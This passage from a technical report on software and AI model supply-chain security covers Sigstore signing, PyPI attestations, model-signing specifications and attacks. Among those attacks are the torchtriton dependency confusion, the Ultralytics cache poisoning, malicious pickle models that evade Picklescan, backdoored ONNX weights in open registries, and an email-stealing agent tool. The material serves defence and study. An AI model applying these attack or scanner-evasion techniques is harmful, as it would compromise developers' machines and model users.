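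In exchange, users have to trust Fulcio. An intruder who took it over could issue certificates in the name of any project. Sigstore's operators could then withdraw trust from Fulcio's key, using a set of master keys that several people at different organisations keep offline. A stolen account or compromised pipeline is more likely. Fulcio accepts any valid token from a provider it trusts, so it will also issue a certificate to a thief who has one. The certificate will appear in the public log, but Fulcio does not monitor the log for misuse. Sigstore's *Security model* leaves that to the owners of each identity.

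### Checking that a log contains an entry

Rekor arranges its log entries in a Merkle tree so that a user can find one signature without downloading millions of entries. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one digest remains. This digest, called the root, depends on every entry in the log, and Rekor signs it.

Take a log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, in which entry 5 records the ferntext signature. Write h5 for the digest of entry 5, h67 for the digest that combines entries 6 and 7, and so on. The user computes h5 from the entry, and the log supplies three sibling digests: h4, h67 and h0123. The user then works upwards:

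```
h45   = H(h4, h5)
h4567 = H(h45, h67)
root  = H(h0123, h4567)
```

If the result equals the root that Rekor signed, entry 5 is in the log. To fake a proof for a missing entry, an attacker would have to find sibling digests that, when hashed with it, produce the same root, which is infeasible with a good hash function.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one sibling hash to the proof. A log with eight entries needs three, and a log with a million needs about 20, which take up 640 bytes as SHA-256 digests. The whole proof therefore fits inside a PyPI attestation, and a user on an isolated network can check it offline.

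The proof does not rule out a dishonest log operator who keeps two trees and shows one to the victim and the other to everyone else. To catch this, independent monitors compare the roots they receive, and outside witnesses can add their own signatures to a root. According to Sigstore, misbehaviour by Rekor or Fulcio might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs.

### What a verifier must check

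Before installing the ferntext wheel, a careful user or installation program would confirm the following:

- The attestation uses a version of the format that the program supports.
- Fulcio issued the certificate and entered it in the certificate log.
- The certificate names the identity that should be signing this package, release.yml in fern-lab/ferntext.
- The wheel's name and SHA-256 digest match the statement's subject.
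- The signature on the envelope fits the public key in the certificate.
- Rekor recorded the signature while the certificate was valid.
- The predicate, if it describes the build, names the expected source repository and a build platform that the user trusts.

The Python Packaging User Guide makes the Rekor check optional, although PyPI does not count an attestation as verified without proofs from both logs.

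The expected identity is the easiest item to leave out. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so an attacker can publish a malicious wheel with a valid signature from a repository called fern-labs/ferntext, and a program that accepts any valid Sigstore signature will accept it. PyPI compares the certificate with the project's registered publisher. A user who does not want to rely on PyPI needs another source for the expected identity, such as the signature on the version already installed.

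Comparing a release's identity with the previous one works only if the program compares the right parts. The certificate also names the branch or tag that the pipeline built from, so a project that tags each release gets a slightly different identity every time. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, replayed this kind of check on 165 packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases. Comparing the full identity set off an alarm for 125 of them, or 75.8%. Ignoring the branch or tag cut this to 23 packages, or 13.9%, but it also discards useful information for projects that maintain old versions on separate branches. The paper's compromise is to require the same repository and workflow file, accept any tag, and still compare branches for those projects.

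Version 1 of PyPI's format permits only ECDSA signatures on P-256, the elliptic curve whose security came into doubt in late 2026. Short-lived certificates limit the danger, because an attacker who recovered an old private key would also need a Rekor entry dated within the ten minutes its certificate was valid. That protection fails for users who skip the log check, and for everyone if the log's own key is on a broken curve. Switching to another curve requires a new version of the format, and existing verifiers must reject versions they do not recognize.

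### Trusted publishing

Sigstore removed the need to store a signing key, but many pipelines still held another secret, the token they used to upload packages. A maintainer created this token on PyPI and pasted it into the pipeline's settings. Anyone who stole it could upload a new version from any computer until somebody revoked it, and a careless maintainer might have given it access to more projects than it needed.

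Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, removes the need for a stored token. The ferntext team registers its repository and workflow on PyPI once. For each release, the pipeline gets an OIDC token from GitHub and sends it to PyPI. PyPI checks it against the registration and returns a short-lived upload token with only the permissions it needs. According to *Attestations* (2024) by Trail of Bits, a security company that helped PyPI build the system, more than 19,000 projects had registered a trusted publisher by November 2024 and had uploaded almost half a million files this way. RubyGems adopted the method within months of PyPI.

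Trusted publishing also helped make provenance publicly verifiable. PyPI can identify the pipeline that uploaded a file from its OIDC token, but it cannot publish the token, which is secret. If it published only the token's details, users would have to trust PyPI to report them correctly. Fulcio accepts the same kind of token and copies the details into a public certificate that anyone can check. This let Trail of Bits make attestations the default in PyPI's standard publishing tool for GitHub, so about 20,000 packages could start producing them without changing anything.

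Trusted publishing gives incomplete protection if old tokens still work. In December 2024, attackers used an unrevoked API token to upload two malicious releases of Ultralytics, an AI package that already used trusted publishing. Santos-Grueiro notes that two other malicious releases came through the project's own workflow. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, credits the attestations with helping responders audit what had happened. The attestations had not stopped the workflow from publishing malicious code. In May 2026, attackers again released malicious packages with valid attestations. PyPI warns projects that they still need to limit who can start a publishing workflow.

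### The case for signing and the record of adoption

Kalu and Davis value signatures mainly for copies of a file outside its registry. They extend their argument to AI agents that choose and install packages while writing code. An agent could automatically check a package's signature before adding it, which would make it harder for an attacker to impersonate a known publisher.

This would help against a poisoned copy of a package that the agent already knows, but not against slopsquatting, where a language model invents a plausible package name that an attacker has registered. The attacker can sign the package properly, and the agent has no earlier publisher to compare it with.

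Kalu and Davis's case also assumes that publishers sign and users check. Both authors had worked on the broadest early study of whether publishers do, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*. It covers packages and models with at least five versions. The figures for 2023 are:

| Registry | What publishers sign | Share signed | Share of signatures valid | Registry's policy |
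|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% | Mandatory since 2005 |
| Docker Hub (containers) | Image versions | 1.0% | 100% | Optional, with a dedicated tool |
| PyPI (Python) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% | Discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | Individual changes | 0.1% | 23.9% | None |

On Hugging Face, publishers had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes, and 296 of those signatures were valid, or about one valid signature for every 6,800 changes. A signature on one change does not authenticate the unsigned changes before and after it. A format for signing all of a model's files together came later.

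Nearly all the failures on Maven Central and PyPI involved public keys that had expired, had been revoked or could not be found by the researchers. Only four of the eight public key servers they tried worked reliably. The method slightly overstates Maven Central's failures, because it counts a signature as invalid even if the key expired after signing. But for 16.8% of the files with expired keys, the publisher had signed after the key expired. Docker Hub had a perfect score because its tool does not let people upload a bad signature. Sigstore's design addresses these key problems, since the certificate comes with the signature and developers have no key to renew or lose.

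Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied what leads people to sign. Registry policy had a clear effect. Signing fell on PyPI after the site removed the parts of its interface that encouraged it, and rose on Docker Hub after an update that showed users more about each image. The SolarWinds attack had no discernible effect on signing in any registry. The researchers looked only for changes within six months, so they could have missed a slower response, but the result is not surprising, since a signature had not stopped that attack.

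Kalu and Davis discuss the choice between securing registries and signing packages. These findings complicate that choice because publishers sign packages when the registry requires it or signs for them.

Attestations have spread further than the older signatures did, though the figures depend heavily on what researchers count. When PyPI launched them in November 2024, 5% of its 360 most-downloaded packages had one, but about two-thirds of the 360 had not released a new version since the feature became available. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation and that more than 20% came through trusted publishers. Among npm packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of a broader sample. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, counted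 every package, including abandoned ones, and found attestations on the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. The higher figures are a better guide for someone choosing a popular, active package, but an AI system's many dependencies usually include some that nobody has updated in years.

Solarin and colleagues also tested whether provenance makes it easier to rebuild a package and compare it with the published copy, the check that could have exposed SUNSPOT. They tried to recover the source code and build instructions for 34,005 packages from four registries, using public information. Packages with provenance did much better, but mostly because careful projects are more likely to adopt it. When they rebuilt the same packages with and without the recorded provenance, using it raised the share that matched the published copy by at most 3.6 percentage points, and on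 RubyGems the share fell slightly.

The records leave out details that a rebuild needs. The publisher of one Python package had used version 3.2.3 of the code generator Cython, but the rebuild used version 3.2.6 and produced different files. Some records also point to the wrong source code. A release workflow may change the source, commit the change and then publish, while the provenance lists the earlier commit that started the workflow. An investigator who relies on that commit will compare the package with code that did not produce it.

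Researchers can count signatures because registries publish them, but checking a signature on a user's computer leaves no public record, so evidence about verification is indirect. When PyPI launched attestations, its specification did not require pip and uv, the usual installation programs, to check them. PyPI checked each attestation on upload, and users had to trust PyPI to serve it honestly. Trail of Bits called this unacceptable as a permanent arrangement and began working on adding verification to pip.

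The closest available count of users comes from npm. In November 2025 pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, gained an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that switch it on, and 37.1% of them exempt some releases. The setting checks only that a release has as strong a kind of evidence as before, not that the provenance comes from the right repository. It also needs an earlier release to compare with. Of 1,654 established npm packages that attackers hit between April 2023 and September 2026, only 289, or 17.5%, had published provenance or used a trusted publisher beforehand. For the rest, the setting would not have refused a malicious upload with no attestation, because earlier releases had no stronger evidence.

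## Attacks reach AI software, 2022 to 2024

Between December 2022 and December 2024, attackers used two popular AI packages, PyTorch and Ultralytics, to get malicious code onto developers' computers. In the same period, researchers found harmful model files on public hubs. Hashes and signed build records could have stopped only some of these attacks.

### The PyTorch nightly incident

PyTorch, an open-source framework for building and training AI models, publishes a nightly version for people who want the latest changes before a stable release. In 2022 the nightly version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project distributed from its own package index. The project had not registered that name on PyPI, and in late December an attacker registered it and uploaded a malicious package.

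PyTorch explained in its notice to users that pip, the usual Python installer, gave PyPI precedence over the project's index. Anyone who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip therefore got the attacker's torchtriton. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. The attacker did not have to break into PyTorch or PyPI, or steal a password.

The package contained a program that ran when a user's code imported the triton library. PyTorch does not import triton by default, so some people who installed the package probably never ran the program. When it ran, it recorded the computer's name, the username and the environment variables, which often include passwords for cloud services. It also copied up to 1,000 files smaller than 99,999 bytes from the user's home folder, and the contents of the .ssh folder, where many developers keep the keys they use to log in to other machines.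 It sent this data out as encrypted DNS queries. Computers use DNS to look up internet addresses, so many firewalls let DNS traffic through.

PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December and published its notice the next day. It told everyone who had installed the Linux nightly version since 25 December to uninstall it, and said the stable releases were safe. It did not say how many people had installed the malicious package. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. The victims could not check this, so they still had good reason to replace any key or password the program could have read.

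The PyTorch project replaced torchtriton with a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. It also withdrew the nightly packages that depended on torchtriton. These changes protected PyTorch, but any organisation that uses an internal package name without reserving it on the public registry is open to the same attack.

A hash check could have prevented the installation, because pip can refuse a file whose digest doesn't match the one the user recorded. PyTorch's notice also gave the SHA-256 digest of the malicious program, which let users search their machines for that exact file.

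### Why loading a model could run a program

The torchtriton attack used ordinary software, which developers know can be dangerous. Until recently, most model files could also run code, but many people thought of them as data.

Saving a trained model requires serialization, which turns the objects in memory into a sequence of bytes. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, which PyTorch used for years as its standard way to save models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the original objects, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Most instructions do something simple, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list, but to rebuild more complicated objects, pickle also has instructions that look up a function by name and call it.

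A legitimate model file uses these instructions to call functions that rebuild the model's tables of numbers. The format does not restrict which functions a file may call, so an attacker can insert a call to one that runs an operating-system command. The command runs as soon as someone loads the file, with that person's permissions. Python can then restore the real weights, so the user gets a model that works normally.

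A pickled model is therefore equivalent to a program, and loading one from a stranger is as risky as running a stranger's software.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor (a table of numbers) with its dimensions, number format and position in the file. The numbers follow. The loader checks the header and copies the numbers into memory. For example, a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each must take 33,554,432 bytes, and the loader can reject a header that gives any other size. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loader to run code.

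Safetensors protects only the weights file. A model's repository may also contain Python code for an unusual design, and a dataset may come with a script that loads it. Some other model formats allow code too. The numbers in a safetensors file can also contain a backdoor that affects the model's answers without running any code. Many pickle files are still in circulation, and for these PyTorch changed its loader in January 2025 so that it blocks calls to functions outside a short approved list by default.

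### Malicious models on public hubs

In August 2023 a security researcher known as threlfall_hax showed how easily an attacker could get into a company's supply of models. The researcher created Hugging Face accounts that looked like the official pages of real companies. Employees of those companies asked to join and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and replace. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researcher also demonstrated a model that worked normally while giving an outsider remote control of the computer. The code was in a Lambda layer, a model component that can hold arbitrary instructions, and did not rely on pickle.

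*Models Are Codes* (2024) gives the broadest count. It describes MalHug, a detection system run at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug checked more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. Some stole passwords or collected information about the computer, and others opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands.

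That is about one malicious model in 7,700. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only what MalHug detected. The rate is also a poor guide to the risk per download, since most people download the same few well-known models.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as malicious. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) looks for models that open a network connection or run a command without the user's knowledge, with the aim of affecting the user. Software can detect the command much more easily than the aim. Hugging Face says in *Third-party scanner*, a page about one of its scanning partners, that code found inside model weights is not always malicious.

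### How hubs scan models

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the site runs every file through a malware scanner whenever someone changes a repository or visits its page. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. A file without a warning is not necessarily clean, because its scan may be pending or may have failed.

By July 2026, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* listed separate checks for malware, dangerous pickle files and passwords left in files by mistake, along with scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Cisco has also agreed to scan every public file with an updated version of ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Users still decide whether to heed the warnings. According to *4M Models Scanned*, Protect AI offers automatic blocking only to customers of its own product, Guardian.

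The pickle check uses Picklescan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft, according to JFrog. Picklescan examines pickle files for calls to dangerous functions. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported malicious models on Hugging Face that Picklescan had missed. The attackers had put their command near the start of each file and damaged the part after it. Python carries out pickle instructions one at a time, so it ran the command before it reached the damage and stopped with an error. Picklescan had to read a file to the end before it could flag dangerous calls, so the damage prevented it from detecting the command. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner, but MITRE warns that other malicious pickle files may still get past it.

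Scanners can also disagree about the same file. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's scanner does not, and vice versa. Where possible, a company would do better to accept only safetensors weights than to rely on scanning pickle files, because a scanner has to recognise each new trick, while safetensors leaves no place for a malicious command. Scanning is still useful for older models and for the scripts that come with models and datasets.

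### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for image recognition, already had signed build records when attackers compromised it in December 2024. They published four malicious versions on PyPI in four days. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) reported in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the added code installed XMRig, which uses the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

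Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that Ultralytics version 8.3.41 appeared on the evening of 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 appeared three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed and stayed up for an hour. The attackers published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 on 7 December.

The first two versions came from the project's own build pipeline on GitHub. Such a pipeline can save time by caching files from one run and reusing them in the next. The attackers tampered with the Ultralytics pipeline's cache, and the pipeline added their code during the build and published the package as usual. The malicious code was never in the source repository, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it, as was also true of the SolarWinds attack.

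PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attestations showed investigators that the first two versions had come through the project's normal publishing workflow, which ruled out a stolen upload token. The malicious code had to be either in the source repository or added during the build, and further investigation led to the cache.

The second pair had no attestations and matched nothing in the source repository. PyPI concluded that the attackers had uploaded them with an old API token that the workflow could still read, possibly one left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Schulz and colleagues attributed all four versions to the compromised workflow. PyPI's account of the second pair is more convincing because the lack of attestations and matching source supports it, and Snyk also found that the attackers had bypassed GitHub's pipeline on 7 December.

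The attestations did not prevent either attack. For the first pair, a user who checked the file's digest, the publisher's identity and the log entry would have found all of them genuine. The signed record correctly identified the workflow that published the file, but that workflow used a poisoned cache. Rebuilding the package from the same source with an empty cache could have revealed the extra code. SLSA's Level 3 rule that builds must not influence one another is meant to prevent this kind of attack.

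An installation program that expected attestations from Ultralytics could have refused the second pair, but pip did not check them. PyPI expects such attacks to become less effective once installation tools check attestations. It also said that if a project keeps releasing through trusted publishing and leaves a token unused, the token is probably no longer needed, and it opened a proposal to help projects find and revoke such tokens. It advised projects to avoid shared caches when building releases and to replace every long-lived password and token after a break-in.

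### AML.T0010 and T1195

ATT&CK's T1195 covers the PyTorch and Ultralytics attacks well because both used software packages. It covers malicious models and datasets less well. MITRE's ATLAS has had a separate technique for attacks on the AI supply chain, AML.T0010, since May 2021. By July 2026, AML.T0010 had six sub-techniques. The newest, for AI agent tools, dates from March 2026.

Since September 2025, ATLAS has also rated the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if someone has shown it in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The ratings matter because ATLAS, unlike ATT&CK, relies heavily on exercises by security researchers. MITRE (2026) has since let users filter the catalogue by rating and has begun updating it monthly.

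Many ATLAS entries list an equivalent ATT&CK technique, but AML.T0010 and its sub-techniques do not. The matches below are an interpretation based on MITRE's definitions.

| ATLAS sub-technique | What the attacker alters | Rating | Closest match in T1195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0010.000, Hardware | Graphics processors and other devices that run models | Feasible | T1195.003, a close match |
| AML.T0010.001, AI Software | AI frameworks, libraries, their dependencies and configuration files | Realized | T1195.001 for libraries and tools, T1195.002 for finished applications |
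| AML.T0010.002, Data | Training data or its labels | Realized | T1195.001 if a loading script runs malicious code; no sub-technique for false or poisoned data |
| AML.T0010.003, Model | A model that others download and use or train further | Realized | T1195.001 if loading the file runs code; no sub-technique for altered weights |
| AML.T0010.004, Container Registry | A container image in the victim's own registry | Demonstrated | T1195.002 in part |
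| AML.T0010.005, AI Agent Tool | A tool that an AI agent can call, or the tool's description | Realized | T1195.001 for packages and instruction files; no clear match for a tool on someone else's server |

One could file poisoned data or altered weights under the main T1195 entry, which covers attacks on "any component of hardware or software". That would lose useful detail, because the software sub-techniques all concern programs and the files that direct them. A security team relying on those sub-techniques would look for unexpected commands and network connections, which a model with altered weights may not produce.

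Many large image datasets consist of a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions found that some of the addresses belonged to expired domains that anyone could buy. For ten popular datasets, they could have bought enough domains to poison the data, which would have required changing as little as 0.01% of it. A domain's buyer could change the images without altering the list, so a hash of the list would still match. To make the change detectable, the dataset's publisher would have to record a hash for each image.

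The agent-tool category includes postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher registered it in 2025 and at first released harmless versions. After it passed 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released a version that secretly copied every email to their own address. A signature check would have shown the same publisher for both the harmless and malicious versions.

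Some governments have begun to use the ATLAS terms. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a cyber intelligence agency, maps its guidance on AI supply chains to AML.T0010. Either catalogue is enough to classify a malicious package, but an incident report that labels a poisoned model only as T1195 would leave out what the attacker changed.

### The open container registries in AML.CS0028

A container registry is a server that stores container images, and many companies run a private one for their own software. *Silent Sabotage*, by Oliveira and Fiser, reports that researchers at the security company Trend Micro found 8,817 private registries on the internet that anyone could open without a password. Of these, 6,259 (71%) also appeared to let strangers upload images.

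The second figure is an estimate, because the researchers inferred write access from the servers' responses without uploading anything. An independent researcher who tried uploading harmless images succeeded in 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or 81%.

The Trend Micro team examined 3,579 registries in detail. They found 480 AI-related images, up from none in 2023, and extracted 1,453 different models from them. Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a format that lets different frameworks share models. Some images belonged to companies that sell facial recognition and traffic offence detection systems to cities.

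In a mock-up of such a registry, the researchers then carried out the attack:

1. They downloaded a container image and extracted its ONNX model.
2. They changed some of the model's numbers so that it would usually work as before but give wrong answers in particular situations.
3. They put the model back into the image and uploaded the image to the registry.

If an attacker uploads the image under its old name and version label, the company's automated systems will fetch it the next time they deploy the software. A traffic camera could then report drivers who had done nothing wrong. The researchers reported no real attack of this kind, and MITRE classifies the case, AML.CS0028, as an exercise.

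T1195 fits this case poorly. It covers tampering before the final customer receives a product, but the company here may have built the image itself and already be running it. The attacker changes the model's parameters and doesn't need to add malicious code. T1195 also treats tampering as a way into the victim's network, but here the attacker gets in through an open registry and may only want to make the model give wrong answers.

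ATT&CK technique T1525 is a closer match. MITRE's *Implant Internal Image* defines it as placing malicious code in an image within a victim's own environment, which describes the registry better but still does not describe a change to the weights. Unlike T1195, T1525 lists code signing as a mitigation, and MITRE notes that several cloud services can require a trusted signature on every image.

Oliveira and Fiser consider the lack of a built-in integrity check the most serious security problem in ONNX. Safetensors has no built-in signature either, but developers can sign models in both formats and keep the signature in a separate file. Oliveira and Fiser recommend using signatures and checksums for models, and storing models separately from container images. A company can also request an image by its digest instead of its version label, as long as it keeps the expected digest outside the registry.

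## Signing whole models: the OpenSSF specification, 2023 to 2026

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a specification for covering all the files of an AI model with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, announced it in June 2025. The signature goes in a separate file, so OMS works with any model format, including safetensors and ONNX, and the publisher does not have to change the model.

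### How a model differs from a package

A Python wheel is a single, usually small file, whereas a large model is a folder that holds weights in several pieces, a configuration file, a tokenizer, a chat template and sometimes scripts. In April 2025 Hugging Face advised publishers to split weights into pieces of about 20 GB and refused any single file above 50 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). By comparison, an operating system's installation image is rarely larger than about 6 GB.

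A publisher could sign each of these files separately, but an attacker could then combine the weights of one release with the configuration file of another, and every signature would still be valid. The publisher could instead pack the folder into one archive and sign that. A one-line correction to the configuration would then mean distributing the whole archive again, and a user who needs only the weights would have to download and hash everything. SHA-256 processes a file 64 bytes at a time, so checking the archive does not require loading all of it into memory, contrary to Red Hat's claim.

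OMS signs a list of the files and their digests. The publisher must still sign again after every change, but only has to distribute the changed file and the new signature. One signature covers the whole list, so verification fails if someone mixes files from different releases.

Models also pass through more teams. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt) is generally not the one that uses it. In between, one company may train it further on medical text and another may convert the weights to a more compact number format. Either step changes the weights, so the original developer's signature no longer matches, and whoever made the new version has to sign it. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature when a model reaches a hub, when a team chooses it for an application, and when someone uses it to make another model.

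### From prototype to specification

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's public code repository to August 2023. That October, Google proposed using Sigstore and SLSA for models. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* describes an early version of the tool, which signed models with Sigstore. Later versions added support for certificates and ordinary keys.

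Version 1.0 came out in April 2025, after about a year of joint work with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, an AI security company. Google (2025) called it stable and recommended signing with Sigstore by default. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, presented the signature file format as a standard that other programs could implement.

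Version 1.1.1 of the tool followed on 10 October 2025 and was still the latest in May 2026. Its package page labels it "Alpha", which seems inconsistent with Google's description of version 1.0. Red Hat publishes its own build, also as a preview, and released version 1.0.1 of it in April 2026, according to PyPI (2026).

### Signing and checking, step by step

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) and Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* document how the tool signs a model:

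1. It computes the SHA-256 digest of every file in the model's folder. By default it skips the files that the version-control program Git keeps there, and it stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, which is a pointer to a file somewhere else.
2. It writes a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement and signs that in an envelope, the same arrangement that PyPI attestations use.
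4. It adds the material a user will need for the check, such as a certificate and a log entry, and saves everything as one file, by default `model.sig`.

To check the model, the user's copy of the tool first verifies the signature on the manifest, which establishes who approved the list of files. It then hashes the files on the user's disk, builds a second manifest from the hashes and compares the two to confirm that the user has the listed files. The statement can also hold information about the model, such as how its developer trained it, but the tool does not yet fill this in.

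A publisher can sign in several ways.

| Method | What the publisher needs | What the user must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore identity | An account with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or a supported build pipeline | The publisher's identity and the service that vouches for it |
| Certificate | A private key, and a certificate from a public authority, a company's own authority or the publisher itself | The certificate at the root of the chain |
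| Plain key pair | A private key, in a file or on a hardware device | The matching public key |

The last column matters because an attacker can replace the certificate or public key in the signature file along with the signature. The tool therefore has no default for verification, and the user has to state whose signature to expect. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) takes the same approach to signed claims about models in general. Users first decide whose claims they trust, then check the signature, and can trust the signer less if a claim turns out to be false.

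Only the Sigstore method records each signature in a public log. Someone who controls the publisher's identity can still sign two versions of a model and give them to different users, because the log will accept both. Google's claim that the log makes this impossible is therefore too strong. As with packages, publishers have to watch the log themselves for misuse of their identity, and Sigstore was still developing a program to help with this when version 1.1.1 came out.

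The documentation's example for a plain key pair creates a key on P-256, the elliptic curve that came into doubt in late 2026. For keys on hardware devices, the tool also accepts the larger curves P-384 and P-521. A publisher choosing a key now has good reason to use one of the larger curves, at least until the tool supports quantum-resistant signatures.

### A model with four files

Suppose the team behind ferntext, the invented package from earlier, releases a small chat model called fernchat. The manifest lists four files:

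| Path | SHA-256 digest | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | 91be…4c07 | First part of the weights, 5 GB |
| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | e03a…b8d1 | Second part of the weights, 3 GB |
| config.json | 27f4…90ac | The model's dimensions and design |
| chat_template.jinja | c85d…1e36 | Rules for laying out a conversation |

The team's build pipeline signs the manifest with its Sigstore identity. A user downloads the model from a mirror that an attacker controls and runs the check, naming the team's pipeline as the expected signer. The result depends on what the attacker changed and whether the user turned on `--ignore_unsigned_files`, which skips any file the manifest doesn't list.

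| What the attacker did | Normal check | Check that ignores unsigned files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| Changed one byte of the chat template | Fails | Fails |
| Deleted config.json | Fails | Fails |
| Added a file, generation_config.json | Fails | Passes |
| Changed the template and signed a new manifest under another identity | Fails | Fails |

After the one-byte change, the template might have the digest 40f2…d97b. The team's signature is still valid because the manifest still contains c85d…1e36, but the file no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker writes the new digest into the manifest, the signature is no longer valid.

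Red Hat tried the deletion on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2 with two billion parameters. After Red Hat removed config.json, the tool reported "Signature mismatch". The check had worked, but the message could mislead an investigator because the signature was intact and a file was missing.

The added file is dangerous because many programs that load models automatically read generation_config.json if they find it, and use its settings to control how the model picks each word. The normal check catches the addition because it hashes everything in the folder. A user might switch on the option so they can keep their own test results in the same folder, but it also lets an attacker add any file. Excluding the test results by name is safer.

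A publisher can open a similar gap by leaving files out of the manifest. One example in Sigstore's documentation excludes README.md, which is usually harmless because the model does not read it. Excluding the chat template would let anyone change it without the signature check detecting the change. Sigstore tells users to verify a model with the same settings the publisher used to sign it, so a user who copies the publisher's command also copies its exclusions and ought to read them first.

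The manifest also doesn't stop the mirror from serving a complete older release of fernchat as the new one. PyPI's name check catches this kind of swap in packages. Unless the signer's identity includes a release number, the user has to learn from another source which release the signature belongs to.

### The cost of hashing

Checking a model requires reading every byte of it. The Sigstore project expects hashing to be the slowest part of both signing and verification. SHA-256 has to process a file's blocks in order, so only one processor core can work on each file. Its signing tool can cut files into 1 GB shards and hash those in parallel. This makes the manifest longer, but a 100 GB model needs only about 100 digests, or 6,400 characters. The tool also supports BLAKE3, a newer hash function that can use many cores on one file.

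Gan and Ghodsi, who built Sentry, a system for checking models on a graphics processor (GPU), measured hashing times on a workstation with a 64-core AMD processor and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and takes up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on the main processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that rate, a 100 GB model would take about five minutes and a one-terabyte model about 50 minutes. A company might accept such a delay once, after downloading a model, but probably not every time a server starts.

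Sentry loads the weights into the GPU's memory and hashes them there. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, about a million for GPT2-XL, and gives each block to a separate thread. It then combines the digests in pairs until one remains, as Rekor does with its log entries. The simplest version first copies all the weights into one continuous stretch of memory, which takes another 8.6 GB. A better version hashes them in place and needs only 54 MB extra.

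The better version hashed GPT2-XL up to 269 times as fast as the main processor when both used the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, the default in OMS, it was at most 30 times as fast on the A6000 and 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The gain was smaller because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256 and already run it fairly fast. The comparison also slightly overstates the GPU's advantage, because the baseline hashed the model in sequence, which leaves most of a 64-core processor idle. Sharding or BLAKE3 would have narrowed the gap.

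A fast check makes it practical to verify a model each time it loads. That would catch changes that anyone, including an insider, makes on the user's disk after the download. But the publisher has to compute the digest the same way, because Sentry's digest of a model is not the SHA-256 digest of its files. Sentry's digest also covers only the weights, so the configuration file and chat template need an ordinary check, which takes almost no time because they are small.

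Spoczynski and Melara (2025), at Intel, propose a similar system in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They also want to reduce the gap between checking a model and using it. If the main processor checks the model before sending it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the GPU's memory could still alter it. Hashing on the GPU shortens that gap. They plan to close it with hardware that isolates the GPU's work and signs a statement about it, but this plan depends on future Intel technology. For models too large for the GPU's memory, their system loads and hashes one chunk at a time.

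Spoczynski and Melara write that checking a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU, and that a model of about a terabyte can take tens of minutes on a CPU. They do not tie these figures to a particular model or machine. They also estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each takes 50 to 100 hours, which works out to 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB and does not quite match their other figures. The GPU claim is still plausible, because the connection they describe carries 32 GB a second, so 100 GB can reach the GPU in a little over three seconds if the disk can read that fast.

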